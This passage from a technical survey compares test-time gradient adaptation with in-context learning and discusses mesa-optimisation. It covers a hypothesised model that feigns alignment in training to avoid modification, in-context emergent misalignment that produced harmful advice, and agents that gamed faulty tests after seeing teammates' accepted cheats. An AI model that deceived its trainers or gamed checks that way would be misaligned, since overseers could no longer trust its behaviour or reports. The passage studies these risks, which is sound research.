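Training on the statement itself worked badly. After 20 passes over each of 100 new facts, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions when they were laid out like the training text, but only 30% in its usual chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% correctly in the chat format. Storing 30 facts in Qwen3-4B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. In most of the additional failures, the model left out the marker that the scoring program looks for, but its accuracy still fell by 14 points under more lenient scoring.

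The other method trains the model to act on a conclusion. Saka had a program query an environment until it found a hidden rule about sets of three whole numbers. Qwen3-8B then labelled new cases with the rule in its prompt, and gradient steps trained it to give the same labels without the rule. After this training, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in its prompt, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. Training on the text of the rule instead left it at 0.50, though it could recite the rule perfectly.

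A similar update to Qwen3-8B changed its GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points. Faster training could still do damage. With four times the step size and correct labels instead of the model's own, the model learned the rule almost perfectly, but its score for following a different rule given in its prompt fell by 18 points.

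## Who sets the goal that the adaptation pursues?

MAML's inner loop reduces a loss that a person wrote, so anyone can find the adaptation's goal by reading the code. A model that adapts in its forward pass acquires its inner objective, if it has one, through training. Researchers have to infer that objective from behaviour or activations, and several objectives may fit everything they observe.

Suppose a forward-pass learner trained only on lines without noise always finds the right slope. It could be minimising the squared error or the absolute error, since both are zero at the true slope. The two can give different answers when a label is wrong. For the examples (1, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 9), the squared error is lowest at a slope of 5, the mean, and the absolute error at 3, the median. A MAML user chooses between these answers by choosing the loss, but the user of the forward-pass learner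 gets whichever one training happened to produce, and couldn't have told which from the training tasks.

### The argument that training can produce an optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a model with an objective of its own. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They call a trained model that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and its objective the mesa-objective.

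The argument starts from the premise that good performance takes a minimum amount of search, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do the search in advance and store the result in the weights, or the model can search when it is given a problem.

The next premise is that searching in advance gets expensive when problems vary. Suppose there are N kinds of problem, each of which needs a different strategy. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a model that can do x bits of search itself, and divides the rest among the N kinds. Each problem then gets

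(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues describe a toy model, with assumptions they call questionable, of how much search training will build into a model. Training has P bits of optimization to apply across N kinds of problem, and must use f(x) of them to produce a model that does x bits of search itself. They don't specify f. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, so the model does 1 bit of search for two kinds of problem and 10 bits for twenty.

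Training tends to produce simple solutions, which may also favour search. A rule for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one.

The argument also requires that gradient descent can reach an optimiser through small improvements. This is a weak point, because a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place.

The last premise is that training selects a model by its outputs, not by its internal objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that reaches doors and an agent that reaches red things earn the same reward. Once the doors are blue and other objects are red, the second agent would still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same point to next-word prediction, where the inner objective and the training loss have to agree only on the training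 data. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues consider, a model detects that it is in training and acts on the training objective only to avoid being modified.

Meta-learning fits these premises well, since the outer loop is designed to present many tasks with different answers. Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and the similar work of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues as the existing research closest to mesa-optimisation. They had no confirmed example of mesa-optimisation and expected it mainly in more advanced systems.

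### Evidence from sequence models

The linear-attention networks that matched a gradient step were trained on regression tasks, so their training directly rewarded a learning procedure. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a procedure would also appear when a transformer only had to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a vector sₜ, and a matrix W turned it into the next one, with some noise. Every sequence had a new random W, so memorising one matrix was useless.

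Their hypothesis was that the transformer fits its own model Φ of the sequence by reducing the inner objective

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over the steps so far

A single trained layer of linear attention performed almost exactly one gradient step on Lₜ, with a learned step size and learned starting values for Φ. Von Oswald and colleagues call this an in-context variant of MAML.

The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. In a seven-layer transformer with softmax, probes recovered the previous item from the first layer's output at the current item. The layer had paired each input with its target, in effect building a training set. In later layers, probes predicted the next item more and more accurately, as they would if each layer reduced the inner objective further. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks also fell as context grew, almost exactly matching those of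 the proposed algorithm run for three and seven steps. This match is more convincing because the algorithm was tuned for its own accuracy and not to imitate the networks.

One experiment shows what can go wrong when training sets the inner objective. The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …. The networks improved with more examples, but their first layer still paired every item with the next, so it treated x₂ as the target for the unrelated y₁. With n examples, the inner objective contained n − 1 such false pairs. These pairs reduced accuracy, and the error briefly rose before it fell. Training a single separator token to put between the examples improved the results considerably. With MAML, the user would have specified the correct pairs.

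Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a toy model of mesa-optimisation and say that more work is needed to determine whether it occurs outside such controlled settings. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* examines whether training converges to such an optimiser even in one linear layer.

In MesaNet, by contrast, von Oswald and colleagues chose the squared error that the model minimises as it adapts, though training still sets the targets. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that building optimisation into a model could make training less likely to produce a separate, learned optimiser.

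### Is fitting a regression a goal?

Two readers quoted in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, an online summary of the earlier regression work, disagreed about what such results mean. davidad called the work strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. nostalgebraist replied that the word "optimiser" is meaningless unless the system can adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximises some function if we choose the function afterwards. On this view, the network performs one fixed calculation that happens to equal the gradient of the squared error, and it has no general procedure that someone could redirect to the absolute error.

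The definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires a system to represent an objective internally, but not to accept new objectives. A single attention layer computes errors and a weighted sum but not a loss, so we think it's doubtful that a one-layer network meets the definition. A deep network that improves its prediction layer by layer is a better candidate.

A more important objection is that fitting the numbers in a prompt isn't a goal in the world. The network doesn't predict what its outputs will cause or choose among them by their consequences, and most worries about mesa-optimisers concern systems that do. One could still call the network an optimiser, since everyone calls gradient descent one and ordinary training has no goal in the world either, but this doesn't address the worry. The evidence does weaken one reason for doubting the 2019 argument, which is that gradient descent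 might never find an internal optimisation procedure. However, it provides little information about which objectives training would produce in a system that acts.

RL² comes closer to such a system, because its activations change in ways that raise its reward. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* considers even this unremarkable, because any good strategy has to use past results when the player doesn't know which slot machine is best. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the strategy involves search. *Selection vs Control* argues that the 2019 definition leaves out control processes, such as a thermostat steering a room's temperature without comparing alternatives. A learner could likewise steer towards an unintended outcome and not count as a mesa-optimiser.

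For language models, it is hard even to say what the inner objective would be. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a blog post, observes that naming Germany's capital doesn't look like a problem for gradient descent. The model would first have to turn the question into a mathematical form, and the regression experiments don't show how it would do that.

### Context that changes conduct

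Examples in a prompt can change a language model's behaviour well beyond their subject, whether or not the model has an inner objective. Researchers first saw this kind of spread after fine-tuning, when models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving reckless advice, also misbehaved on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt could have the same effect without any weight update. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it was stronger when instructions gave priority to the context.

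Their prompts presented the harmful answers as earlier responses and ended where the model's own response should begin. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content or this format caused the misaligned answers. They presented the same eight answers, which gave risky advice about money or extreme sports, either as example responses or as excerpts from documents. They repeated this with ten sets of answers per subject and put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro each time. Example responses raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for money and 31.6 for sports compared with documents, which produced under 1%. The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to money or danger. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for instance, the model recommended cutting off social support.

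Documents also had an effect when the prompt told the model to continue their style and attitude. With this instruction, 54.3% of answers to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned in both subjects. The same instruction with harmless documents of equal length produced no misaligned answers. Misbehaviour therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain this result. The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

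*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could read one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Each agent also had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests and to report a task it couldn't complete. All the agents ran on released models with fixed weights, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna.

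When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. These cheats weren't planted, so some of the difference could come from problems on which agents were more likely to cheat anyway. Vaid therefore also tested agents with planted records. One accepted cheat in a planted record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

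The starting rate of 44% is high because these agents had also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. So the agents seem to have learned from the context what counted as success, as well as a method that worked.

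The change lasted about as long as the context. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All the tasks had the same kind of flaw, so the effects may differ in size on other work. Still, the results show that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves when its context includes other agents' work.

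### What each method leaves to inspect

| | Gradient steps at test time | Adaptation in the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A loss in the code | Only inferred from behaviour or activations |
| Cause of a change | The gradient from each example | The prompt, which an inspector can edit and rerun |
| Result of adapting | Changed weights, which an inspector can test before use | Activations, which change with each query |
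| How to undo it | Restore the initialisation | Remove the text |

People can read the prompt, so Vaid could change one label and measure the effect, and Liu and colleagues could stop two attacks with a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. In each test, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to 0 of 105. But knowing which text matters doesn't reveal the computation it causes. Vaid's agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can omit a model's actual reasons. A probe tested whether Llama 3.1 8B's activations represented cheating as permitted. On a scale where 1 meant explicit permission, the activations scored 0.49 with the accepted label and 0.35 without labels, and the margins of error overlapped.

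Changed weights can be just as hard to interpret. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models towards and away from misbehaviour. Patterns in the LoRA matrices that earlier work had linked to misalignment didn't consistently track what the models did. A single score for behaviour can also mislead. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

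These fine-tuned models had an explicit loss, but it measured only the narrow training task, so it didn't prevent the misbehaviour. The starting weights seem to affect how a model behaves outside that task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

MAML has the same weakness, because its initialisation comes from training. Suppose a new task's examples show white dogs and dark cats. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both give a low loss, so which one the network adopts depends largely on which features the initialisation makes easy to use. A written objective didn't help the agent that kept going left in the sparse navigation task either. In Finn and Levine's universality proof, the trained weights supply the whole procedure that answers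 the query. Reading MAML's loss therefore shows what the inner step reduces on the examples, but not what the adapted network will do with a query unlike them.
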